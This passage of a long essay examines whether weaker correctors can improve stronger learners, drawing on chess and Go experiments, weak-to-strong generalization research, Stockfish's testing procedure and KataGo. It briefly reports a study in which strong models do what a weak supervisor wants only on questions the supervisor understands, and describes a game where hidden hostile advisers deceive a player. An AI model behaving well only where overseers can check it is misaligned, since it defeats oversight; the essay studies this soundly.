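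In the tag-team format, a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult. This is like requiring the strong program to accept a much weaker player's correction at random, about half the time. In hand-and-brain chess, which is also popular with human players, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weaker partner (the hand) chooses a move for a piece of that type.

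The researchers built three kinds of adapted program:

- The tree agent combines Maia's network with a search, so it looks ahead through the moves that a player like Maia would probably make.
- The expector has models of the other players. In the tag-team format, it considers everyone who might make the next two moves and picks the move with the best average prospects. In hand-and-brain, it averages over the moves its partner might make with each type of piece.
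- The attuned agent is Leela after further training on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

Each adapted program, partnered with Maia, then played a team of the ordinary Leela and Maia. The table gives its share of the points and, in the last column, its score against Leela in normal chess, without partners. Hamade and colleagues report two slightly different values for each of two hand-and-brain results.

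| Adapted program | Tag team | Hand and brain | Normal chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55.0% or 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% or 56.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |

All three beat the ordinary Leela in both team formats but lost to it heavily in normal chess. Being weak and similar to Maia was not enough to win as a team, since a team of two Maias scored only 7.5% in the tag-team format.

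By Leela's evaluation, the expector's own moves lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability, compared with 1.16 for the opposing Leela's. But its partner's moves lost only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the opposing Maia's. A critic who compared each of the expector's moves with the engine's first choice would have marked many as mistakes, even though they helped the team win.

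Some of this came from the expector setting traps for the opposing Maia, which a learner with a weak corrector would not normally have the chance to do. A version that only tried to help its own partner scored 57.0%, and one that only set traps scored 62.5%. The 57.0% figure is the better guide to how much a learner could gain by preparing for bad interventions.

The hand-and-brain games show how a strong player's correction can fail when the partner follows only part of it. In about 40% of moves, Leela named a type of piece that Maia would not have moved. In about half of these cases, Maia found the move Leela had chosen, which saved an average of more than 5 percentage points of winning probability compared with Maia's own choice. In the rest, Maia made a different move with that type of piece and lost about 2 points compared with its own choice.

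Programs adapted to one partner did not always work well with another. The expector designed for the 1100-level Maia scored 53.0% with the 1900-level Maia, while the tree agent dropped to 41.5%. The researchers suspect that the programs had learned to set traps that a 1900-level player doesn't fall for. Programs designed for the 1900-level Maia still beat Leela when paired with the weaker Maia, though mostly by smaller margins.

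They also tested the expector with 23 networks that imitate particular people rated 1400 to 1900, using a general Maia as its model of each. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead of Leela with 18 of the 23. But when its partner was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the 1100-level Maia, it scored only 44.0%. The programs had adapted to the ways people err, and knowing only a partner's strength would not have been enough. No people took part, so these results don't show how the programs would do with partners who adapt to them.

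### People choosing whose advice to follow

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested how well 102 tournament players in Lebanon judged advice. The players evaluated 20 positions by choosing one of four values, from a large advantage for White to a large advantage for Black. After each set of ten, they saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser was an international master rated 2335, who was right on 75% of the positions. The other was an unrated casual player who was right on 15%, which is worse than guessing.

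Some players knew which adviser they were seeing. When they disagreed with the master, they adopted the master's answer only about 40% of the time. When they disagreed with the casual player, the lower-rated half of the group adopted the casual player's answer 14% of the time and the upper half 9.5%. Other players knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be the master or the casual player. Among them, the lower-rated half adopted 27% of conflicting answers and the upper half 15%, and Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad.

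The master's advice raised the share of correct answers by 9.6 percentage points in both the upper and lower halves. The players could have gained a further 22 points in the upper half and 30 in the lower by following whoever was more likely to be right. They judged advice mainly by the adviser's reputation, but gave even that too little weight. Doing better was hard because they had four minutes to review ten answers and saw neither moves nor reasons. They never had to choose between two advisers who contradicted each other.

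The choice is even harder when some advisers are trying to make the player lose. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed giving players advice from both friendly and hostile chess programs without saying which was which. The best move can seem bizarre, and a hostile program can offer the same reassurances as a friendly one, so a friendly program would have to find strong moves that also look good to the player.

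*Deception Chess* reports a small 2023 trial of this idea with human advisers. Alex played against a chess program while getting advice from one honest adviser and two who were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers, who posted as aphyer, was the honest one.

At move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, privately agreed it was best but tried to put Alex off by inventing a worry that the queen might be trapped. Alex played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the worry was justified, so Aphyer had accidentally saved Alex from a possibly decisive blunder. Later in the game, the honest adviser suggested giving up material to reach a winning endgame, but the others found this too suspicious to follow.

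Alex said he had focused on judging the moves rather than working out who was lying, and that recognising a good move was much easier than finding one. That approach worked here, but the liars gave mostly good advice at first to win his trust, and the program collapsed before aphyer had done much damage. The advisers were also only somewhat stronger than Alex.

In a second game, the player was a beginner and the three advisers were rated about 1900. Short of time, he followed a liar's advice to capture a rook, which let his opponent take his queen, although the honest adviser had called the move a terrible blunder. The advisers had found it difficult to explain lines more than a move or two deep to someone so much weaker, so they argued mostly about general principles, where a false argument is harder to expose. The organiser ran no more games. A comment on the first game suggests that language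 models with access to chess engines of various strengths could now play all five roles. This would provide enough games for proper statistics but, like using Maia, would not show how real people would choose.

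## Training a stronger system on weaker players' judgements

The players in these experiments decided whether to follow advice on one position at a time, so a bad decision led to only one wrong answer or bad move. Programs often train on human judgements, adjusting their networks until their choices resemble those their correctors approved, and then play without the correctors. A mistaken judgement can then do more damage than a single bad override, because the program may repeat the mistake in every similar position. But the training set also contains thousands of other judgements, which may outweigh the mistaken one.

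A learner that obeys a single corrector can only match that corrector, but one trained on many correctors' judgements can become better than all of them, or worse than it was before. The result depends largely on whether the correctors make different mistakes or the same ones.

### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose annotators choose between two candidate moves in many positions, each annotator is right 70% of the time, and the learner is trained to make the majority's choice. If the annotators err independently, their mistakes rarely coincide, so the majority is usually right.

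Suppose instead that the annotators share a prejudice against giving up material. The right move is a sacrifice in a fifth of the positions, and each annotator picks it only 10% of the time. In the other positions, each is right 85% of the time. Every annotator is still right in 70% of positions overall (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10), but the majority rejects nearly every good sacrifice.

| Number of annotators | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared prejudice |
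|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 80% |

If training completely replaced its own judgement, a learner that was already right in 90% of positions would rise to 98% with the 25 independent annotators and fall to 80% with the 25 prejudiced ones. Individual annotators are equally accurate in both groups, so measuring their accuracy wouldn't reveal which group the learner has. Measuring how often they agree wouldn't help either, because the prejudiced annotators agree most often about the sacrifices, where they are wrong. Analysis by result is a bias of this kind, since it leads different annotators to praise the same winners' moves.

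Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made a similar comparison with science questions in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal values that a language model computes for each question. The weak classifiers could use only some of these values, while the learner could use all of them and so could reproduce a weak classifier's mistakes exactly. After training on the weak classifiers' answers, the learner was hardly more accurate than they were. The researchers then flipped some of the correct answers at random, until the labels were wrong as often as the weak classifiers had been. A learner trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

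### Chess networks that beat the players they learned from

Real players' errors are partly independent and partly shared, so experiments are needed to find out whether a program can surpass the people it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in the written record of a chess game. The games came from the website Lichess, and the three main networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They never received the rules or a picture of the board. To estimate each network's rating, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

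Such a network gives every possible move a probability. If it draws its moves at random from these probabilities, it imitates a player picked at random from the crowd, including the blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator of this kind can't do better than the best player it learned from, because its expected result in each position is the average of those players' expected results.

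The network can do better if it favours the most likely moves. Sampling at a temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose 40% of players would choose a good move and 30% would choose each of two bad ones. The network plays the good move 40% of the time at τ = 1, about 47% at τ = 0.5, and about 90% at τ = 0.1. When τ is close to zero, it almost always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players in its data.

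At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Neither surpassed the players it was trained on at high temperatures. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

The gain came mainly from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the first network, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The lower temperature also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways.

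Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because its data were less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players chose more similar moves as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two successes and one failure, and the comparison of moves covers few middlegame positions because most of these occur only once. The first two networks reached about the same rating from different data, so 1500 may have been the highest rating that networks of this size could reach without the board position as input. Training a larger network on the same games would help to test this.

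All three networks began with no knowledge of chess, so the experiment shows that weak players' games can teach a beginner to beat those players. It doesn't show that the same games would improve a program that is already stronger than they are. Zhang and colleagues also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a network can find ideas a human expert could not.

Varied errors are only one way for a learner to surpass its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large collection of facts and simulated experts who wrote about them. In the first experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

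Because non-experts often share misconceptions, Abreu and colleagues also simulated specialists, who each knew some subjects better than others. A model could become accurate even when each specialist knew only a tenth of the facts or less, if there were enough specialists and they wrote mostly about what they knew. For example, one chess annotator might be right about 90% of endgames and 50% of attacks, and another might have the opposite strengths. If both comment equally on everything, 70% of the comments in each field are right. If each makes nine of every ten comments in their own field, 86% are right, even though neither annotator knows more than before. Books that cover whole games lose this advantage, because the annotator has to comment on every phase of play.

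### Chess puzzles labelled by a weaker model

In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, the learner and its corrector were both language models from the GPT-4 family. The learner was larger and usually the better player. Both models' earlier training included records of games between players rated 1800 or higher. The task was to read the moves leading up to a Lichess puzzle and give the first move of the solution.

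The experiment had four steps:

1. A small model trained on 50,000 puzzles with the correct answers.
2. It then labelled 50,000 new puzzles with the move it considered most likely, and some of these labels were wrong.
3. A larger model trained on the small model's labels.
4. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trained on correct answers.

The researchers tested all the models on 5,000 further puzzles and calculated the share of the performance gap that the larger model had recovered:

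share recovered = (accuracy after weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy after correct answers − small model's accuracy).

If the small model solves 40% of the puzzles, and the larger one solves 80% after training on correct answers but 50% after training on the small model's labels, the share of the gap recovered is 10/40, or 25%.

When the learner was close in size to its corrector, it recovered more than 40% of the gap in some cases. With the smallest correctors, it recovered almost nothing. For any given corrector, the share recovered fell as the learner's size increased, and the learner's accuracy levelled off and may even have declined. In the study's 22 language tasks, by contrast, larger learners recovered more.

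A positive share doesn't mean that the training helped. The formula compares the learner with its corrector, but once a learner has surpassed its corrector, the relevant comparison is with how well it played before the training. If the larger model in the example could already solve 55% of the puzzles, training on the weak labels lowered its score by 5 points, even though it "recovered" 25% of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that some large models with much weaker correctors solved fewer puzzles than the same models had without any puzzle training. These cases are the most direct evidence in chess that a weaker player's judgements can make a stronger system worse.

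Training in smaller steps reduced the problem. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a third, larger model, which in turn taught the final learner. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the final model instead of levelling off. For a person, this would mean teaching a program only slightly stronger than themselves and letting that program teach the next. The method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all when the models were learning to predict which chatbot answers people preferred.

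One way to clean up the labels is to keep only those the weak model is most confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the top 5 to 20% and found that this helped when about 60% of the weak model's labels were right, but stopped helping once 70 to 80% were.

The second is to remove all the wrong labels. A weak corrector is right mainly about easy positions, so most of the remaining labels will be for easy positions. The researchers tested the effect of this by training models only on correct answers to easy puzzles, with the maximum rating set between 800 and 1300. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. A strong player who studies only beginners' puzzles may therefore get no better at hard ones, where improvement matters most, even if every answer is right.

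### Training that lets the learner disagree

Ordinary training penalises the learner whenever it differs from its corrector, including when the learner is right. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this with an auxiliary confidence loss. A loss is the quantity that training tries to minimise, and theirs was

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, s).

For a yes-or-no question, f is the learner's probability that the answer is yes, w is the weak corrector's, and s is f rounded to 0 or 1. The cross-entropy, CE, measures how badly a prediction p fits a target q, and equals −q·ln p − (1 − q)·ln(1 − p). The weight α determines how much the learner's own answer counts.

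Suppose the corrector gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the learner gives it 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the learner towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the formula instead pulls it towards a mixture of the corrector's 0.3 and the learner's own answer rounded to 1, which is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the learner can keep most of its disagreement. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest learners and 0.5 for the others. They also chose the rounding cutoff so that half of the answers in each batch counted as yes.

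On the language tasks, the method raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest corrector and the largest learner. The learners also copied fewer of the corrector's mistakes. When the learner was only slightly stronger than its corrector, the method helped little or made results worse.

The researchers did not test it on chess. Their way of setting the cutoff is practical only for questions with few possible answers, and a chess position can have dozens of legal moves.

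The formula preserves every confident answer, right or wrong. It should help a learner that is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its corrector, as a much stronger chess player probably is. But it would also preserve confident mistakes that a weaker corrector could have fixed, such as KataGo's high estimates for its ring-shaped groups. A learner with the wrong aims would keep those aims too.

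Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) mathematically linked a learner's gain to how much its answers still differ from the weak labels after training. But learners can also differ from their supervisors in unwelcome ways. According to the summary of *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, strong models did what the weak supervisor wanted on questions the supervisor understood, but not on those it didn't. A corrector who tested such a learner only on familiar positions would wrongly conclude that the training had worked.

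### Human games and self-play in Go

A system can avoid its correctors' errors by learning without them. AlphaGo Zero, the successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, learned Go entirely from games against itself. DeepMind also trained a similar network on expert human games and used the same search method with both. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes three comparisons between the two networks.

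The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it after about 20 hours of training. The network trained on human games levelled off at a rating of about 3500, while the self-taught one rose above 4000. The researchers also tested both networks on a collection of professional games. After about 15 hours, the self-taught network was better at predicting the winner from a position, although it had never seen a human game. But it was worse throughout training at predicting the professionals' moves.

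Ranking the two networks by how often they agreed with experts would therefore have put the weaker one first. Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure of progress while a learner is weaker than they are, but once it surpasses them, some of its best moves will lower its score.

DeepMind (2017) said the new method was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The comparison supports this only in part. The human games were a fixed collection, while the self-taught network's games improved as it did, so the difference may come partly from a continuing supply of better examples. The network trained on human games also ended up about 500 points above Klein's rating for the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, so learning from people had not limited it to their level. Search accounts for much of that. Klein reports that the largest AlphaGo Zero network was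 rated 5185 with search and 3055 without it.

Human examples had also been useful in the original AlphaGo. Its developers tried to improve the network that had learned from human moves by having it play against itself. The improved network was worse at suggesting moves for the search to examine. The developers suspected that people consider a wide range of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the network to concentrate on a single best one.

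### Does human judgement set a ceiling?

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more broadly against human judgement in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains that they want AI systems to learn by acting in the world and receiving feedback, instead of relying on what people already know.

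Silver and Sutton object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing where it leads. A system trained this way is rewarded for the expert's approval, so if it tries a strategy that is better than the expert realises, it earns nothing and has no reason to try it again. In a passage quoted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". For example, if AlphaGo had learned from the commentators' first reactions instead of from the results of games, it would have learned to avoid Move 37.

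But the ceiling can be higher than the judges' own level of play. People can often recognise a good move that they would not have found, so a system that proposes many moves and learns from their approval can come to play better than they do. Combining many judgements also removes scattered errors, as it did for two of Zhang and colleagues' networks. The ceiling is then set by what the judges can recognise as a group, which in the invented example was 80%, compared with 70% for each annotator alone. Adding more annotators with the same prejudice can't raise it.

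Learning from results has its own gaps. Self-play probably left KataGo with its flaw in judging ring-shaped groups. People who understood the flaw could have pointed it out in advance. The rules of chess and Go also define winning. In tasks without such a definition, somebody has to decide which results to reward, so training still depends on human judgement.

### Learning chess from written comments

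Human annotations seem a natural source of training data, since annotators judge which moves were good and often explain why. In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019) tried to build a chess program from such annotations. They thought comments would be more informative than game results, because a result is weak evidence of whether any particular move was good.

The researchers began with about 300,000 commented moves from an online chess forum and added material from six other websites. One model picked out the comments about the quality of a move, and a second classified these as positive or negative. That left about 15,000 moves. A neural network then learned to predict, from the board before and after each move, whether the comment was positive. To play, the program chose the move whose predicted comment was most positive.

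The program won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. It had trouble delivering checkmate, so the researchers stopped each game after 40 moves and used Stockfish to determine which side had the better position. It also won both its games against a version of DeepChess, a program that learned from the results of more than a million positions, but only when DeepChess was limited to looking one move ahead. This is a very low standard of play, since almost any club player would beat a random mover every time.

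Errors could come from the second model's classification of the comments or from the comments themselves. The model classified 91% of a test set correctly, but it misclassified some comments with unusual words, labelling "Execrable play" as praise. More importantly, the commentators could misjudge a move, and the 91% does not measure this. They were forum users of widely varying strength, and Kamlish and colleagues did not check their opinions of the moves with an engine.

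The poor result therefore doesn't show that bad advice was the main problem, because the training set was also tiny and the program hardly searched. Training the same network on 15,000 moves labelled by Stockfish would have shown how much the commentators' mistakes mattered. The method also reduced every comment to good or bad, which threw away the explanations.

### Criticism without a verdict

Explanations can be useful even if the learner ignores the verdict. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests this by having a strong language model answer a question, a weaker one comment on the answer, and the strong one then revise it. The weak model doesn't have to supply the right answer; its comment might only suggest that a condition is missing or that a special case needs checking.

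Besides the mathematics problems described earlier, the study used difficult science questions and a test of how precisely a model follows instructions. To see how much the quality of the criticism mattered, the researchers also reused single comments for several answers to the same question. A "helpful" comment, if one existed, had led the model from a wrong answer to a right one, and a "misleading" comment had done the opposite. When the model made several attempts at a question, the question counted as solved if any of the final answers was right.

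| Criticism | Science, 4 attempts | Science, 16 attempts | Instructions, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| A new comment on each answer | 77.3% | 90.4% | 72.1% |
| One helpful comment, reused | 80.3% | 92.4% | 73.8% |
| One random comment, reused | 72.2% | 87.4% | 71.3% |
| One misleading comment, reused | 68.2% | 83.3% | 68.3% |

When the model had four attempts at each science question, misleading criticism lowered its score by 6.6 points compared with no criticism. Bad advice caused only part of this loss, since reusing even a random comment lowered the score by 2.6 points. Reuse may have made the four answers more alike, which would reduce the chance that one of them was right.

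On the instructions test, by contrast, the model did better with misleading criticism than with none. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having a second try. The study didn't test the strong model revising its answers without criticism, so it can't show how much the weak model's comments added. With a single attempt at the science questions, the gain from criticism was only 1.5 points.

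The researchers then used the comments for training. In each round the strong model answered questions, received criticism and revised its answers. The researchers kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to give, without criticism, the answers that criticism would have made more likely. Because the model produced new answers in every round, the criticism could change as its mistakes changed.

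Its average score on the instructions test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The peak is the best of ten measurements on the same questions, so it probably overstates the improvement.

This method also depends on knowing the correct answers, which the researchers needed to decide which comments to keep. A learner without a stronger judge doesn't have those answers. The weak model never had to give a verdict, but the training still required one from another source. In chess, that source could be a much stronger engine or the result of playing the position out.

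## Testing corrections before accepting them

Training on a weaker model's comments still required correct answers from another source. Chess and Go developers have a similar problem. They play far worse than the programs they are trying to improve, so they usually can't tell whether a proposed change will help just by looking at it. Instead, they judge it by the results of games.

### How Stockfish's developers test a change

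Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish's code. The program is then the learner and the volunteer is the corrector, although the volunteer edits the code instead of suggesting a better move. An edit might change how soon the search stops exploring an unpromising line. It affects many positions, so it can improve play overall even if it makes some moves worse.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the usual procedure:

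1. The volunteer edits a copy of the code and submits it to Fishtest, the project's public testing system. Each test covers one idea, since a good idea could otherwise carry a bad one through.
2. Other volunteers' computers play the new version against the current one. Each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move.
3. If the change passes, it goes through a second test with six times as much thinking time.
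4. If it passes again, the maintainers review the code. They can still refuse it, for example because it adds too much complexity for a small gain.

The games come in pairs, with each version playing White once, so an opening that favours one side doesn't favour either version. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, analysing the results by pair also substantially reduces the computing power needed for testing.

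### The sequential test

Playing a fixed number of games wastes time on changes that are obviously bad, but a developer who stops as soon as the score looks good will accept many worthless changes. In *The SPRT without draw model, elo model or whatever*, Michel posted code for a better stopping rule. Another programmer, Ferdy, compared it with Stockfish's rule by testing changes to a different chess engine. After 17 games, one change had six wins and five losses, an apparent gain of 20 Elo points. After 6,565 games, it had 94 more losses than wins. Stockfish's rule rejected the change at that point, while Michel's was still inconclusive.

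Both rules are versions of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the size of the gain. After each batch of games, the tester divides the probability of the results under the larger gain by their probability under the smaller one and takes the natural logarithm, which gives the log-likelihood ratio (LLR). For error rates of 5% in each direction, the test accepts the change when the LLR reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or about +2.94, where the results are 19 times as probable under the larger gain. It rejects the change at −2.94, and the games continue while the LLR is between the two bounds.

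Fishtest states the two gains in normalised Elo, which divides a version's average score above one half by the standard deviation of a single game's score and multiplies the result by about 347. This keeps the expected length of a test from depending on how many games are drawn. If t is the observed value before that multiplication, and t₀ and t₁ are the values under the two hypotheses, then after N games

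LLR ≈ (N/2) · (t₁ − t₀) · (2t − t₀ − t₁).

In May 2026, for example, it took 78,172 games for a change to Stockfish's numerical settings to pass its first test with an advantage of a fifth of a percentage point. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records 20,207 wins, 19,894 losses and 38,071 draws in that test, which compared gains of 0 and 2 points of normalised Elo. The average score was 0.502002, and the results of the game pairs imply a standard deviation of 0.2122 per game, so t is 0.002002/0.2122, or 0.00943. The two hypotheses give t₀ = 0 and t₁ = 2/347.4 = 0.00576. The LLR is therefore 39,086 × 0.00576 × (0.01886 − 0.00576), or 2.95, just over the bound.

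The change then passed a second test with stricter bounds. Both tests used very long time limits, because the developer had tuned the settings for slow games. In fast games, the change lost an estimated 1.5 Elo points, give or take 1.5. Whether a correction helps can therefore depend on how much time the player has to think.

A pass is also weak evidence of how large a gain is. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, warns that the test indicates only which of the two hypotheses fits better. Tests that stop during a lucky run tend to overstate the gain.

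### How well games separate good changes from bad

The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's standard bounds as 0 and 2 for the short games and 0.5 and 2.5 for the longer ones. These bounds are enough to calculate how often a change of a given value should pass, assuming it is worth the same at both time limits.

| True value of the change, in normalised Elo | Passes the first test | Passes both tests |
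|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 98.5% |

The two tests together accept a change worth 2 points about 1,300 times as often as a worthless one. In the earlier arithmetic, a learner with 97% accuracy needed a filter that accepted good corrections about 14 times as often as bad ones.

The second test matters because good changes are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 13,000 changes are worth 2 points and the rest are worth nothing. About 285 good changes and 635 worthless ones would pass the first test, and about 232 good changes and 8 worthless ones would pass both.

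The real share is similar. For version 15, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, or about 1.5%. Many of the 13,000 were probably variants of the same idea, so the share of ideas that worked may have been higher. The new version was 36 Elo points stronger than the last, an average of less than 0.2 points per retained change. So correctors whose proposals nearly always fail can keep improving a program that none of them could beat, if the tests are good enough.

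Testing takes a lot of computing. By the same theory, rejecting a worthless change in the first test takes about 160,000 games on average. Volunteers' machines played roughly a billion games in the year before version 15.

### Removing the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's developers had spent years using such testing to tune its hand-written evaluation, a large collection of human judgements about chess. In August 2020 they added a neural network that also evaluated positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network was 93 Elo points stronger than the hand-written code in 60,000 fast games, and 89 points stronger in 40,000 games with more time and processors. The gap later grew to about 250 points, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*.

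The developers kept the old code for several releases. It was faster than the network, so Stockfish used it in positions where one side was so far ahead in material that precision hardly mattered. The developers also hoped ideas from it might improve the network or the search, but this did not happen.

Stockfish removed its classical evaluation code on 11 July 2023, according to Soszynski's *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three matches of 100,000 games each, in which the version without this code was weaker by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points. The maintainers removed it anyway because it made up about a quarter of the program and needed maintenance. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

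Fishtest has a separate test for simplifications, with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25, because shorter code is useful even if it doesn't win more games. Removing Stockfish's classical evaluation lost more Elo than this test normally allows. If the measured losses were exact, the removal would have passed less than once in 6,000 tries. Games could measure how much the old code contributed, but people had to decide whether two Elo points justified maintaining it. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, syzygy (2023) called this a judgement call on which people could reasonably disagree.

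The old evaluation's rules were useful when the developers accepted them, but most stopped being useful once something better served the same purpose. A correction that once passed a test may therefore need testing again as the learner improves.

### Human analysis as a place to look

KataGo's developers also use human analysis to point the program to positions that people have studied, and the program works out the best move itself.

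David Wu tried this on a Go problem from 1713, number 120 in the Japanese collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. Many players consider it the hardest ever composed. Some early choices start to matter only a hundred moves later, and people have studied the problem for years without settling the answer. Writing for Jane Street, Wu reported that earlier programs, including KataGo, had almost completely failed on it.

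Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week, starting from its strongest network at the time. About 70% of the training games began from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. A sixth of the problem games began from the problem's first position, and the others began at random points in human solutions or in lines that KataGo had rated best. Wu did not give the program human judgments of which moves were best or who was ahead. To find the best possible score, he also adjusted the compensation points so that each starting position was even by KataGo's estimate and an imprecise move could lose the game.

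During the week, KataGo kept finding known human variations and changing its mind about them. Only in the last few days did it find the "guzumi" move, one of the strangest that people had discovered. By the end it confirmed most of the surprising human tactics, but it also found what appeared to be a few mistakes in side variations. It proposed three new moves in the main line as well. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, whereas KataGo expected White to win by 1 or 2. (Part of the uncertainty came from a difference between Japanese scoring and the rules KataGo used.)

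Early human study seemed to support the new moves, but Wu did not consider the problem solved. In a few lines of play, KataGo's estimate was far from the result it reached by playing on. In others, it needed tens of thousands of simulated continuations to find what seemed to be the right move.

Wu didn't run a comparison without the human positions, so we can't tell how much they helped. But the design limits the harm that wrong analysis can do. If a human line contains a mistake, KataGo plays some training games from a position that good play would never reach. Training KataGo to copy the line would have taught it the mistake.

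Nate Morse told Lantz that members of an online computer Go group still look for positions that KataGo misreads, usually very complicated fights over whether a group of stones survives, because the developers like to train on them. If the developers use these positions the way Wu used the old problem, even a mistaken report wastes only some computing time.

### Filters for a single correction

A learner often has to judge one move without being able to play thousands of games to test it. Several less demanding checks would catch different errors described in the earlier sections.

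| Filter | Errors it would probably catch | Errors it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper search on the proposed move | Alekhine's losing pawn move in game 96; the apparent slip of the pen in game 31 | KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups |
| The corrector's record in similar positions | Alekhine's repeated neglect of perpetual check; Lee Sedol's harsh verdicts on his own openings | A rare slip by a normally reliable corrector |
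| Agreement between independent correctors | A reply that one annotator overlooked, as in games 24 and 94 | Bias towards the winner; Gusev's and Leitao's shared belief that the queen sacrifice won |
| A concrete refutation | Alekhine's general fear of opening a line for Black's rooks; the first objections to move 37 | A faulty line whose flaw the learner also overlooks |

None of these would help with a mistake the corrector doesn't mention, such as Bogoljubow's losing rook move in the Tartakower game, because there is no correction to test.

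The simplest way to test a correction is to search deeper, but the learner should play the proposed move on the board before searching. An engine that only searches the original position for longer may still neglect the move. Stockfish's developers explain that their program discards more than 90% of moves during its search, and can therefore miss short checkmates that a simpler program would find. Entering the corrector's move, as Nickel did with the queen check that Günes had missed, forces the program to examine it. This won't help if the program also misjudges the positions that follow, as KataGo did with the ring-shaped groups.

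A corrector's record should count only disagreements, and it takes time to build. If a corrector has been right in eight of ten disagreements about blocked positions, coin flips would match or beat that record about 5% of the time. A learner who checks twenty kinds of position should therefore expect about one such record by luck. The trained manager in the Maia and Leela experiments also used the position to decide which engine to trust, but the manager stopped helping once Leela was much stronger.

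Requiring correctors to agree is a stronger test, if they are independent. Suppose a learner is 97% accurate, its correctors are 70% accurate, and two mistaken correctors choose the same wrong move a third of the time. In 1,000 positions, one corrector offers 21 good corrections and 291 bad ones. Two correctors agree on about 15 good corrections and 29 bad ones, so following them still does harm. Three agree on about 10 good and 3 bad, so the learner improves. If the correctors learned from the same books, most of this advantage disappears.

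Asking for a refutation works best when the learner is the stronger player. A stronger learner who sees Alekhine's line only has to find the reply Alekhine overlooked, while a bare "?" gives the learner no line to check. But a flaw in the line does not prove that the proposed move is wrong, as with Alekhine's 44.Bd3 in game 41, so the learner should look for a better continuation before rejecting the move. Some good corrections also can't be supported by a short line. Naroditsky's decision to aim for a blocked position rested on a general weakness of engines, and requiring a forced win would have ruled it out.

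The confidence loss is a cruder filter than any of these, since it protects whatever the learner already believes strongly.

### Work without a cheap referee

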